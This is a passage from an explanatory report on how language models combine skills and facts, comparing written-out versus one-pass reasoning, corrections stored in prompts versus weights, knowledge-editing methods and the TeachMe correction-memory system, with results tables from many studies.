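| Three linked problems, 8-billion-weight model (*Composition-RL*) | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| Three linked problems, 14-billion-weight model (*Composition-RL*) | 70.1% | 80.4% |
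| Three linked problems, 30-billion-weight model (*Composition-RL*) | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models in *Composition-RL* could already solve many linked problems without special practice, presumably because their original training included many solutions in which one result feeds into the next. The near-zero score in the first row comes from functions that the model had only used alone, so it is a poor guide to how a present-day model will combine familiar skills, though a better one to what may happen when developers add an unfamiliar skill.

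### Adding a skill to an existing model

A developer who teaches a model a new skill in isolation should therefore not assume that the model will combine it with its other skills. To check, the developer needs to hold some combinations back from training and test the model on those. Testing the skill alone, or only in combinations from the training data, will not reveal whether the model fails to combine skills in new ways.

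The remedy does not require examples of every combination. The string experiments suggest that a model that practises combining some of its skills will become partly able to combine the rest. The results on withheld functions suggest that it will do better if the practice includes the new skill. A sensible plan would be to fine-tune the model on short chains that combine the new skill with a few old ones, then use RL on different chains. The chains should be short at first, so that the model solves some of them and has successes to learn from. Practice on sequences also improves single operations, so this training need not weaken the new skill on its own.

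The order of training could still cause problems. Yuan and colleagues taught all 25 functions before the model practised any pairs, and Kong and colleagues returned the missing functions within the same round of RL. A developer might instead add a 26th function to a finished model. The model might apply its general procedure to the new function straight away, or the new round of single-function training might bring back the tendency to handle one function and stop, which would also damage the old combinations. To find out, the developer could teach the new function alone, test the model on problems that nest it inside the old ones, and then retest the old pairs.

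Unlike either kind of developer, a user who types a correction supplies only a fact or a rule, so the model must already have the skills to use it. If the answer requires both inheriting a property and counting, the user can state the rule about baleen whales and the number of blowholes, but cannot give the model practice at combining the two steps.

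## Does the model need to write out its intermediate steps?

A present-day model can write down the result of the first of the blowhole question's two steps before it starts the second. The 2020 RoBERTa model had to reach its answer in a single pass through the network's layers.

A question from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates the difference: in which city was Russ's spouse born? The model has learned separately that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To answer in one pass, its early layers must identify Russ's spouse as Hay, and its later layers must look up where Hay was born. The name "Hay" isn't in the text, so the later layers receive only a pattern of numbers from the early ones, and they can find the birthplace only if that pattern works as a cue for it.

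When the model writes out its reasoning, it first writes "Russ is married to Hay". It makes a new pass for each word, and each pass can draw on everything written so far. Once "Hay" is in the text, the model only has to say where Hay was born, which it learned to do in training.

### Two invented facts

A model may answer a two-step question about real people correctly because it has already read the answer. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 sets of facts like the one about Russ, Hay and Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the individual facts, with each question phrased in 30 ways. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-step question, answered both with and without written steps, to give the models practice at combining facts. They then tested the models on the two-step questions for the other 243 sets.

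All four models could recall the single facts, and they did well on the two-step questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure assigned the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers. When Balesni and colleagues removed the worked examples from the training data, Llama's accuracy with written steps fell considerably.

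The order in which the network stores the facts probably doesn't explain why the model fails without written steps. If the fact about Hay's birthplace is in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ's marriage, the pass has already gone by it when the model identifies Hay. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy would be around 50%. The researchers also trained Llama to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, and accuracy without written steps stayed at chance.

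They suspect instead that the model's internal form of a name differs between output and input. "Russ is married to Hay" trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to use "Hay" as an input. Nothing in the training makes the two forms match. Writing the name down solves this because the output then becomes an input.

### When the model already knew one of the facts

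Users' corrections usually combine one new fact with one that the model already knows. Balesni and colleagues tested a version of this with Llama 3 8B. They taught it only the new fact, for example that an invented person called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen likes Scala best of all programming languages. They then asked questions that also needed a fact it might already know, such as the year Nadia's favourite language was released. Asked for each fact separately, the model recalled over 99% of the new ones and about 65% of the old ones. Without writing out its steps, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. This is clearly above chance, so models can combine facts in one pass, but it is less than a third of the roughly 65% that the model knew enough to answer.

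*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found a similar gap after fine-tuning three models on changed facts, such as a real person's new citizenship. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time. But without written steps, they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that went one step further, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. They scored 51–54% on the same kinds of questions about facts they had learned before fine-tuning. Many of the wrong answers were just the new country's name.

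Shi's experiments support the idea of a mismatch of form. Shi took a model's internal representation of a country from a neutral sentence ("This is about Japan") and copied it into the place in the question where the model should have worked out the country. This raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55% on a fill-in-the-blank version of the test, so the second step was working but had been getting the wrong input. Shi then changed the fine-tuning so that the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" would produce nearly the same representation as the country's name. Accuracy without written steps rose to 62–71%, higher than for facts the models knew before fine-tuning.

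In the whale example, the order is reversed. The model already knows the first fact, and the user supplies the second. This order might be harder if developers trained the user's sentence into the weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small networks on 40,000 invented facts, 95% of which could also appear in two-step training examples. The networks learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had served as a second step in training, even when the first fact had not. They kept failing if the second fact had appeared only alone.

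Their explanation is that the lower layers can answer a single-fact question by themselves, so the upper layers only learn to pass the answer on. In a two-step question, the lower layers handle the first step, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they haven't been trained to do.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of limit with biographies of 100,000 invented people. A model that recalled 97% of the single facts got 1% of the two-step questions right. Adding training text that combined facts about some of the people raised this to as much as 76% for those people, but accuracy stayed at 1–2% for everyone else. A new correction is like a fact about one of the people left out, because no training text has combined it with other facts.

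RoBERTa nevertheless combined its own knowledge with stated rules in one pass and usually got the right answer. Its task was easier than those in these later tests, though. The rule was in the input, where every layer could use it, so only one fact had to come from the weights. RoBERTa also only had to mark a hypothesis true or false, whereas the later tests require a model to produce the answer, such as a name or a date.

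### Whether one-pass composition is improving

The failures depend partly on how a network is trained and built. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, removed the failure in a small network by changing only how they presented the single facts. They showed each fact a second time with a placeholder in front, which put it in the position of the second step in a two-step question. The network then answered questions that combined facts it had only seen alone. This worked only if the facts used in two-step examples also appeared in the new format.

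Another approach is to run the same layers twice, so that the second step can use the layers that learned the single facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this design on the questions that had failed, and accuracy rose from near zero to 84–97% for invented symbols and 66–79% for sentences about real facts. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a similar network with fewer two-step examples for each fact, and it answered at most 1.2% of such questions correctly. They then passed the first run's result to the second in the form the network uses for input words, which is much like writing down the intermediate answer internally. Two of their three versions became almost perfect when trained only to predict answers. When trained to predict every word, as language models are, the better of these reached 78% on average and then declined, finishing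 anywhere from 14% to 86%.

More training data can also help, but according to Karmim and colleagues, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. Models are slow to learn to combine facts in one pass even when the prompt contains all of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test where the prompt contains three people's birth years, three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about when one of those other people was born. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion words and word parts, answered correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained a few hundred words of unrelated text.

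The largest models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions that combine real facts unlikely to appear together, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
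| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini's maker provides no way to turn its reasoning off, so there is a small chance that it was reasoning out of sight. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so today's models would probably score higher.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% instead of 60% on two-step questions. The numbers hold no information about the answer, so the model must benefit from the extra computation they allow. Some of the benefit of written reasoning may also come from the extra computation rather than from the content of the steps.

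A model that answers at once may therefore fail to use a correction that it would use correctly if it wrote out its reasoning. A user could ask it to work step by step before adding more statements.

### When the intermediate result is there but the model still fails

Written steps do not guarantee that a model will combine skills in a new way. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, studied this with changes to English sentences. One turns an active sentence into a passive one, and another turns a statement into a question. Applied in that order, they work as follows:

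1. "The artist applied the makeup for the photoshoot" becomes "The makeup was applied for the photoshoot by the artist".
2. That sentence becomes "Was the makeup applied for the photoshoot by the artist?"

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ten such transformations and on several nested pairs. They trained one version of the model with the intermediate sentence and another with it hidden. They then tested both versions on two pairs absent from the training data, with and without the intermediate sentence in the input. The table gives the share of answers that were exactly right and, in brackets, the share that had most of the right words.

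| Test | Intermediate sentence shown in training | Intermediate sentence hidden in training |
|---|---|---|
| One transformation | 96.4% (98.8%) | 96.4% (98.6%) |
| Familiar pair | 0% (87.0%) | 0% (81.9%) |
| Familiar pair, intermediate sentence supplied | 82.7% (84.6%) | 74.4% (75.8%) |
| Unseen pair | 0% (45.8%) | 0% (49.3%) |
| Unseen pair, intermediate sentence supplied | 4.9% (9.9%) | 8.5% (32.2%) |

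Showing the intermediate sentence in training helped somewhat with familiar pairs but not with unseen ones. In the last row, the models were given the intermediate sentence, so they had only one transformation left to do. They could do single transformations 96% of the time, yet they almost never completed an unseen pair. The instruction named the pair by a combined label, such as "A+C", and the models had apparently not learned that this meant "do A, then C".

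Other parts of the table are harder to trust. The models scored exactly 0% on pairs they had trained on, even though over 80% of their answers had most of the right words, which suggests a problem with the format or the scoring. The looser measure is too lenient because the passive sentence about the makeup and the question made from it contain the same words, so a model that stopped after the first step could get credit for both. The experiment also had only two unseen pairs and about 500 examples of each nested pair, so it is weak evidence about larger models with more training.

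Balesni and colleagues got much better results with written steps, probably because their models had practised on hundreds of two-step questions of exactly the same form as the test questions. Only the people and cities in those were new, whereas Chen and colleagues tested new combinations of skills.

### Splitting a task into separate calls

When a model writes out its reasoning, every step stays in one growing text. The longer the text gets, the less it resembles anything the model saw in training, even if each step is simple. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, avoid this by having a program split the task. A harness is the software around a model that decides what goes into each prompt. Their harness, called a Recursive Language Model, keeps a long input outside the prompt, as data in a programming environment. The main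 model writes code that cuts the data into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and collects the answers.

Suppose the task is to count how many of several thousand messages are spam. The main model writes a loop that sends small batches of messages to copies of the model, which label them. Ordinary code then adds up the labels. With eight times as many messages, the loop repeats eight times as many times, but no copy gets a longer or less familiar prompt. The researchers call such a task "locally in-distribution", meaning that every call receives a familiar kind of problem even though the whole task is new.

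The researchers trained Qwen3-30B with RL on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the training texts had 32,000–64,000 tokens (words or word parts) and the test texts had 2–4 million. With the recursive harness, scores on both the short and long versions rose during training. Without it, the model often learned the short versions better, but its scores on the long versions improved less. The comparison puts the model without the harness at a disadvantage, because some of the long texts exceeded its normal length limit, which had to be extended artificially.

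Separate calls explained the success only on some tasks. Others, such as following links in a graph, can be solved with ordinary code, and a harness that could run code but not call other copies of the model also did well on them. The copies mattered when each piece required understanding language, as in sorting questions by type. On those tasks, a more conventional coding agent learned habits that worked only on short inputs, such as reading a fixed portion of the data or writing out long lists by hand.

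Training on one subject also helped with others that can be split in the same way. For example, a model trained to sort questions by type got better at detecting spam. But the gains from training on the short tasks were small on eight harder benchmarks that required other ways of splitting.

| Average score on eight harder benchmarks | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 22.6 | 30.5 |
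| Recursive harness, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Recursive harness, RL on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Recursive harness, RL on tasks designed for these benchmarks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Recursive harness, fine-tuning on worked solutions to such tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

The harness made the weaker model worse until it had further training, and RL on the short tasks only brought it back to the level of the bare model. The stronger model benefited immediately. The largest gain came from showing it how to split each kind of task. To do this, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark, work out how to split them, and design practice tasks that could be split the same way.

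### Choosing the steps and catching errors

The wording of the question about Russ's spouse includes the steps needed to answer it. The whale question doesn't mention mammals, so to write a useful first step, the model has to think of the whale's class rather than its size or its diving. The user's sentence about mammals is a strong hint, but the blowhole question gives less help because the model also has to realise that it should count. Writing out its reasoning gives the model room for the right steps, but it still has to work out which steps those are. The models of Yuan and colleagues also wrote out their reasoning, and they still left out nested functions until they had practised on pairs.

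A wrong step also affects everything after it. When RoBERTa had a link wrong, the mistake was hidden inside the network, and the experimenters had to ask about the link separately to find it. If a model writes "A whale is a fish", the user can often see the wrong link and correct it. This makes correction in plain language easier, though Balesni and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

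Splitting a task limits the errors that come from working in an ever longer text. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab chose 87 tasks that their fine-tuned model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them at random into chains of four. If the tasks did not affect each other, the model would complete about 0.975⁴, or 90%, of the chains. It completed 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in one text, and 77.5% after further training to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself. When it was only given a hint to hand over the rest, without that training, it completed just 47.2%, so the model had to learn this way of splitting as well.

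The chains were also more forgiving than ordinary use because the test checked each answer before giving the next task and allowed a second attempt. A wrong result could stop the chain but could not pass unnoticed into the next step. The near-perfect proof-writing system for SimpleLogic also had a program checking every step. When a model reasons from a user's correction, usually only the user can check the steps.

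## Does a correction combine better with other knowledge in the prompt or in the weights?

After a user types "A mammal has a belly button", the system can either put that sentence in later prompts, or developers can train it into the model's weights. RoBERTa needed training to combine a statement in its input with what it already knew. More recent studies examine what that training should contain, and whether a model can use a fact as well from its weights as from the prompt.

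### One fact from the prompt, one from the weights

Cheng and colleagues built questions that require combining facts in the prompt with facts in the weights. In one, the model has to give the occupation of the business partner of Global View's chief editor. The prompt names the new editor, Amina Khan, and the model has to recall a fact about Khan's business partner. All the people are invented. The researchers divided 39 relations, such as spouse and sibling, into two groups. They trained facts about the first group into the weights and gave facts about the second group only in prompts. Each question took two to five steps, and the model learned to write out the steps.

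The researchers first fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on the two skills separately, using about 88,000 questions that it had to answer from its weights and 2,700 that it could answer from the prompt. They then used RL on 12,800 questions that needed both sources. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy directly on about 181,000 combined questions.

The test questions had three levels of novelty. At the first, the sequence of relations, such as business partner and then occupation, had already appeared in the combined training questions, but about other people. At the second, the relations were familiar but their sequence was new. At the third, the question included a relation that no training question had used.

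| Training | Familiar sequence | New sequence | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on the separate skills, then RL on the separate skills | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on the separate skills, then RL on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on combined questions only | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| Fine-tuning on separate and combined questions together | 80% | 63% | 43% |

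Fine-tuning only on combined questions gave the best results on familiar sequences and the worst on new relations (another table in the paper gives an even lower score for new relations, 8%). The two separate skills did not combine well by themselves, and more practice at them didn't help. RL on combined questions made them combine better, using less than a tenth as many of those questions as the first method.

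Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL can create the ability to combine two skills, but only in a model that already has both. When they taught just one of the skills first, the same RL helped much less. Results from repeated attempts support this conclusion, as they did in the string experiments. When the model had learned the skills separately, its lead over the same model before RL persisted even with 512 attempts at each question. When the researchers had instead fine-tuned it on combined questions, the lead disappeared by 32 attempts, which suggests that RL had only strengthened an existing ability.

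However, the last row of the table weakens the case for RL. Fine-tuning on all the kinds of question together reached 43% on new relations without RL, so much of the benefit seems to come simply from including the separate skills in the training.

RL also changed where the model went wrong. Among questions that it got wrong both before and after RL, its first mistake before RL was usually in a fact from the prompt (86%), while after RL it was usually in a fact from the weights (70%). Mistakes in facts from the weights are better for a user, who can state the fact that the model failed to recall.

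Talmor and colleagues trained RoBERTa directly on combined examples, the method that did worst here on new relations. RoBERTa still did well on part-whole relations, which its training excluded, perhaps because its true-or-false task was easier.

### Skills that the prompt demonstrates

Users can also teach by example instead of stating a rule. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can combine two skills learned this way. In one task, an asterisk before a pair of words means the model should replace each word with its opposite, and a hash sign after the pair means it should swap the two. With both symbols, "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor". The prompt contains examples of each operation alone and a few of both together, but never explains the symbols.

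The models got better at combining the two operations when given more examples of the combination, but usually got worse when given more examples of each operation alone. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points when the number of examples for each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and adding examples of an operation made them more likely to perform just that one.

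Writing out the steps did not reliably solve this. Given "Grow Respect" with both symbols, a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It then only had to swap the words, but it applied both operations again and answered "Respect Grow". With 30 examples of each operation and two that combined them, average accuracy across the 12 models was 64% without written steps and 67% with them. It rose to 73% when the researchers also labelled every example with the step it demonstrated.

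The tests did not include the strongest models of 2025. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, one of the better models tested, rose from 77% to 92% with written steps alone. The unexplained symbols also make the task harder than most corrections, which users can put into words. Still, a user who teaches two skills by example should probably include an example that needs both.

### Correct facts that don't help

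Facts stated in words can also fail to help. For *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 questions about general knowledge, programming and mathematics, most of which depend on several facts. One is where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. They first asked the model about each fact ten times. If its most common answer was wrong, for example because it still named Rishi Sunak as prime minister, they added the correct fact to the prompt.

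The eight models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o4-mini, improved surprisingly little when the prompt included the correct facts, and sometimes they did worse. Their performance fell further when the prompt also included facts meant for other questions. The models sometimes left a supplied fact out of their reasoning, or used all the facts and still reasoned badly.

This is much less encouraging than the 2020 result, where stating the facts that RoBERTa had wrong corrected most of its errors. But RoBERTa's questions needed only one step of inheritance, whereas these rely on four or five facts on average. Automated checks also flagged about 6% of the supplied facts as incorrect, though that is too few to explain the whole problem.

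### The same facts, read or learned

A fair comparison of the prompt with the weights has to present the same facts both ways. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either put the training texts in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt or fine-tuned the model on them, then asked it questions that required an inference.

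The difference was greatest for reversals. The texts named fictional celebrities and then described them, for example as the director of a certain film. In the test, the model had to give the name from the description. It was almost always right when the texts were in its prompt and almost never right after fine-tuning on them.

Another test resembles the whale example. The researchers took real facts about animals and objects and replaced the words with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The model should infer that gruds are rony from "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony". Putting the texts in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin. When the only information in the texts about a category was which larger class it belonged to, the model did poorly with either method. A user is in this situation when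 their rule about mammals has to apply to an animal the model knows little about.

Fine-tuning improved a great deal when the researchers had a language model read the training texts in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning then worked about as well as putting the texts in the prompt, and in many cases better. So fine-tuning can produce flexible knowledge, but drawing the inferences beforehand takes extra computing time. A model that reads the correction in its prompt need only draw the inferences that the current question requires.

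### Writing facts into the weights one at a time

Users' corrections come in one after another, so a system that trains them into the weights has to keep updating the same model. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this with invented facts, most of which conflict with what the model already knows. One invented fact is that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked five kinds of question about each fact.

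| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change phase? | It melts below −10 °C. |
| Paraphrase | What does Zorvathine do at temperatures under −10 °C? | It melts. |
| Application | How can you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C. |
| Composition | Could a solid Zorvathine container hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it. |
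| Counterfactual | What would cooling do to Zorvathine that it wouldn't do to an ordinary metal? | Melt it. |

To answer the composition question, the model must combine the new fact with an old one, that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C. If it answers only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it has stated the new fact without saying what happens to the container. This answer counts as correct under lenient marking but not under strict marking, so the difference between the two scores measures how often the model states the new fact without using it.

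The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights either on the same statement repeated in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples. The varied examples included rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, consequences of it, and contrasts with common knowledge. After training on one fact, lenient scores were 26–28 percentage points higher than strict ones with repeated statements, but only 3–4 points higher with varied examples.

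Varied examples helped even when none of them spelled out the fact's consequences. When O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on 24 varied prompts that only asked it to recall or reword the fact, the gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement brought no consistent improvement on questions that required using the fact.

The researchers then trained the smaller model on twenty facts, one after another, and tested it on the first nineteen. Under strict marking, it answered 1% of the questions correctly when every fact had been taught by repetition, and 46% when every fact had been taught with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

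The result depended on how the researchers had taught the later facts. In another experiment, they taught one fact, then ten more, and tested the first.

| How the first fact was taught | Accuracy after ten repeated-statement facts | Accuracy after ten varied-example facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching a correction well is therefore not enough to protect it, because a careless later update can make it unusable. The earlier fact may still be in the weights, though. When a model taught by repetition could no longer answer any question about a fact, it still gave the original sentence a higher probability than before training. More than two thirds of its wrong answers about such facts contained material from a fact taught later. The model seems to have learned to answer all sorts of questions with recent facts. Varied examples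 may also work better partly because they change the weights less, which the researchers did not control for.

In the experiment, a model taught twenty facts with varied examples answered about 46% of the application and composition questions correctly from its weights. The same model got 77% right when the researchers put the relevant fact back into the prompt. This test favours the prompt, because a real system would first have to find the relevant fact among the twenty.

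The updates also reduced the model's accuracy on a mixed set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions from 81% to 62%. Its accuracy when using entirely new facts from the prompt fell from 83% to 74%. Storing some corrections in the weights could therefore make corrections in the prompt less effective.

### Editing a single fact

Researchers in knowledge editing try to change one fact in a model's weights and leave everything else alone. Some methods fine-tune the model, and others locate the part of the network that stores the fact and overwrite it. Early tests checked whether the model gave the new answer and whether unrelated answers stayed the same, but not whether related facts changed too. For example, if Lionel Messi moves to a team in another country, his country of residence should also change.

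*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and tests for them with a benchmark named RippleEdits. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then be able to name the professions of Prince's siblings, which requires it to use the new fact and then an old one. It should also be able to name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which requires it to work out first that the founder is Prince.

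The three editors in the study averaged between 38% and 66%, even though the researchers counted only edits that had succeeded and questions whose underlying facts the model knew. Writing the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better overall. With LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, it beat the editor ROME by 29 points on average. In some cases it did worse than editing; on recent facts, for example, GPT-NeoX answered 54% of the questions that followed on from the new fact after a ROME edit, but only 29% with the fact in the prompt. Non-answers such as "unknown", which are less likely to mislead a user than a wrong name, made up 71% of LLaMA's failures with the fact in the prompt and 45% after a ROME edit.

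*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced multi-step questions and reported that existing editing methods "fail catastrophically" on them. It proposed leaving the weights unchanged and storing the edits in a separate memory.

Editors have improved since then, but the best-known ones have opposite weaknesses. Shi compared several on questions from that test, with the models answering without written reasoning. Fine-tuned models did poorly on questions that continued from the new fact to an old one, but one model got 81–89% right when the new fact was the last step. AlphaEdit, which writes the new fact into the early layers that process the subject's name, did better on the first kind, with 46–53% right instead of about 30%, but got only 2–12% right when the question did not name the subject. *SUIT* (2025) reports a similar split on RippleEdits. AlphaEdit and the paper's own newer editor both answered about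 half of the questions that continued from the new fact, but none that reached the subject indirectly.

In the whale example, the user's fact comes last and the question never mentions mammals, so an editor like AlphaEdit would probably do badly and fine-tuning well. But the 81–89% may overstate how well fine-tuning works. When Shi fine-tuned models on a single changed fact, they kept only 26–42% of their correct answers about the same relation for other subjects. AlphaEdit preserved nearly all of these answers, and Shi's own method of fine-tuning preserved 46–66%. A model that tends to give its newly learned answer to every question of that type will be right whenever that happens to be the correct answer on the test. That tendency would be a problem for a user who wants to correct only one person's citizenship.

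Researchers disagree about why changed facts are hard to use. Shi attributes the difficulty to the mismatch of form, while others point to where the network stores the fact. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes facts that fine-tuning stores outside the layers used for multi-step reasoning, and reports that moving them into those layers restores much of the lost ability. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a related problem with ROME, which edits only one layer even though different questions need the fact in different layers. The paper's remedy is to write copies of the fact into several layers, from the 5th to the 20th.

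Other recent editors bring gains but still leave many errors. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), an editor that changes only the parts of the network involved in a chain of reasoning scored about 49% on multi-step questions with GPT-2 XL, a small, old model, compared with about 25% for ordinary fine-tuning. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a score 9.4% higher than the best earlier editor's, with the largest gain on four-step questions. But this score only measures whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so the model could still give a third answer. The method also received the other changed facts in each chain, which a user who corrects one fact would not supply.

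Developers can also have another model write practice questions for each edit. Shi found that this did not help on questions that continue from the new fact, where models scored 27–34%, about the same as with plain fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues did find a benefit from varied examples, but their questions were easier in one respect. The question about the container names Zorvathine, so the model can recall the new fact directly. Shi's questions don't name the new country or anything else that would lead straight to the old fact about it.

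### Choosing where to keep a correction

Some research favours the weights. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured how deeply a model adopts a new fact and found that prompts and targeted edits both fell short. Fine-tuning on many generated documents that treat the fact as true often worked, although facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile. The model had to do more than answer related questions. It also had to hold to the fact when challenged and represent it internally like facts from its original training.

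Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge, so that researchers could test how it behaves under false beliefs. They counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from. An ordinary Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time on simple questions about the fact. After fine-tuning on documents about 10,000 other facts, it did so 86% of the time. But the ordinary model often used the fact and failed only because it cited the prompt. A correction may not need to meet this standard, since a user who has corrected a model would hardly mind if it acknowledged the correction.

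The training left at least one difference between a fact in the prompt and a fact in the weights. When users insisted that authoritative sources contradicted the fact, the model with the fact in its prompt abandoned it more often than models with the fact trained into their weights. Each of the latter models had needed 10,000 generated documents to learn a single fact.

Fine-tuning can also work better than putting knowledge in the prompt when developers know what kind of questions to expect. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieving documents into the prompt. Fine-tuning on plain text barely helped, but fine-tuning on questions with their answers gave the highest accuracy overall. Such training teaches the model both the facts and how to answer that kind of question, so the result is weak evidence about what happens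 when a user types a one-sentence correction.

The prompt is therefore the better place for most individual corrections. The model can use the correction immediately and in more ways, and deleting it leaves the weights unchanged. But the system has to find and supply the correction each time, and a prompt full of other facts can make the model's reasoning worse.

Training makes more sense for corrections that are well established and needed often. The evidence favours training on varied restatements of the correction and on inferences worked out beforehand, and doing the same for every later update. Developers should then retest earlier corrections and related facts that the model already had right. For a rule about mammals, they would need to check that the model applies it to bats and horses but not to salmon. Most of the editing tests change a fact about one person or thing, so they reveal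 little about how well a rule about a whole class would persist in the weights.

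## Do users' corrections help on questions they have not asked?

To save users work later, a system has to find a stored correction when it applies to a different question. Talmor and colleagues proposed a correction memory for this in 2020 but did not build one. Two of them, Tafjord and Clark, soon helped to build one. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a question-answering system that keeps its users' corrections while its weights stay fixed.

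### How TeachMe uses a correction

TeachMe answers school science questions with a language model of 11 billion weights. It works as follows:

1. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "A magnet can attract a penny".
2. The model writes premises from which the statement would follow. TeachMe then asks the model whether each premise is true and discards the set if the model says no to any of them.
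3. TeachMe scores the remaining sets, picks the answer with the best one, and shows the user its premises.
4. If the answer is wrong, the user marks a premise as false or adds a missing fact. TeachMe saves the correction as a sentence and tries again.
5. For a later question, TeachMe searches its memory for sentences that share words with the question and puts up to five of them in the model's input. It also makes the model try a set of premises that begins with each retrieved sentence, so that the model has to consider them all.

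In the paper's main example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, with the explanation that magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe still answers yes, but its explanation now relies on a second false premise, that a magnet can attract copper. When the user marks that premise as false, TeachMe changes its answer to no.

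The memory now contains "A penny is made of copper" and "A magnet cannot attract copper". When the user later asks about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieves the sentence about magnets and copper, adds the premise that a copper pan is made of copper, and answers correctly.

### Simulated and real users

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first tested TeachMe with a simulated user on two sets of science questions, OBQA and QuaRTz. Each question came with a core fact, such as "Metals conduct electricity". During teaching, whenever TeachMe got a question wrong, the simulated user supplied the core fact for that question. The researchers then gave TeachMe new questions without help. In a smaller experiment, eight real users did the teaching.

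| Test questions | Model answering directly | TeachMe before teaching | TeachMe after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA (500) | 75.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| QuaRTz (557) | 74.1% | 73.6% | 75.9% |
| Selected OBQA questions, real users (26) | not reported | 38% | 55% |

Teaching helped in every test, but part of the gain with simulated users only made up for accuracy that TeachMe had lost by having to find premises. The taught system was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering directly on both sets.

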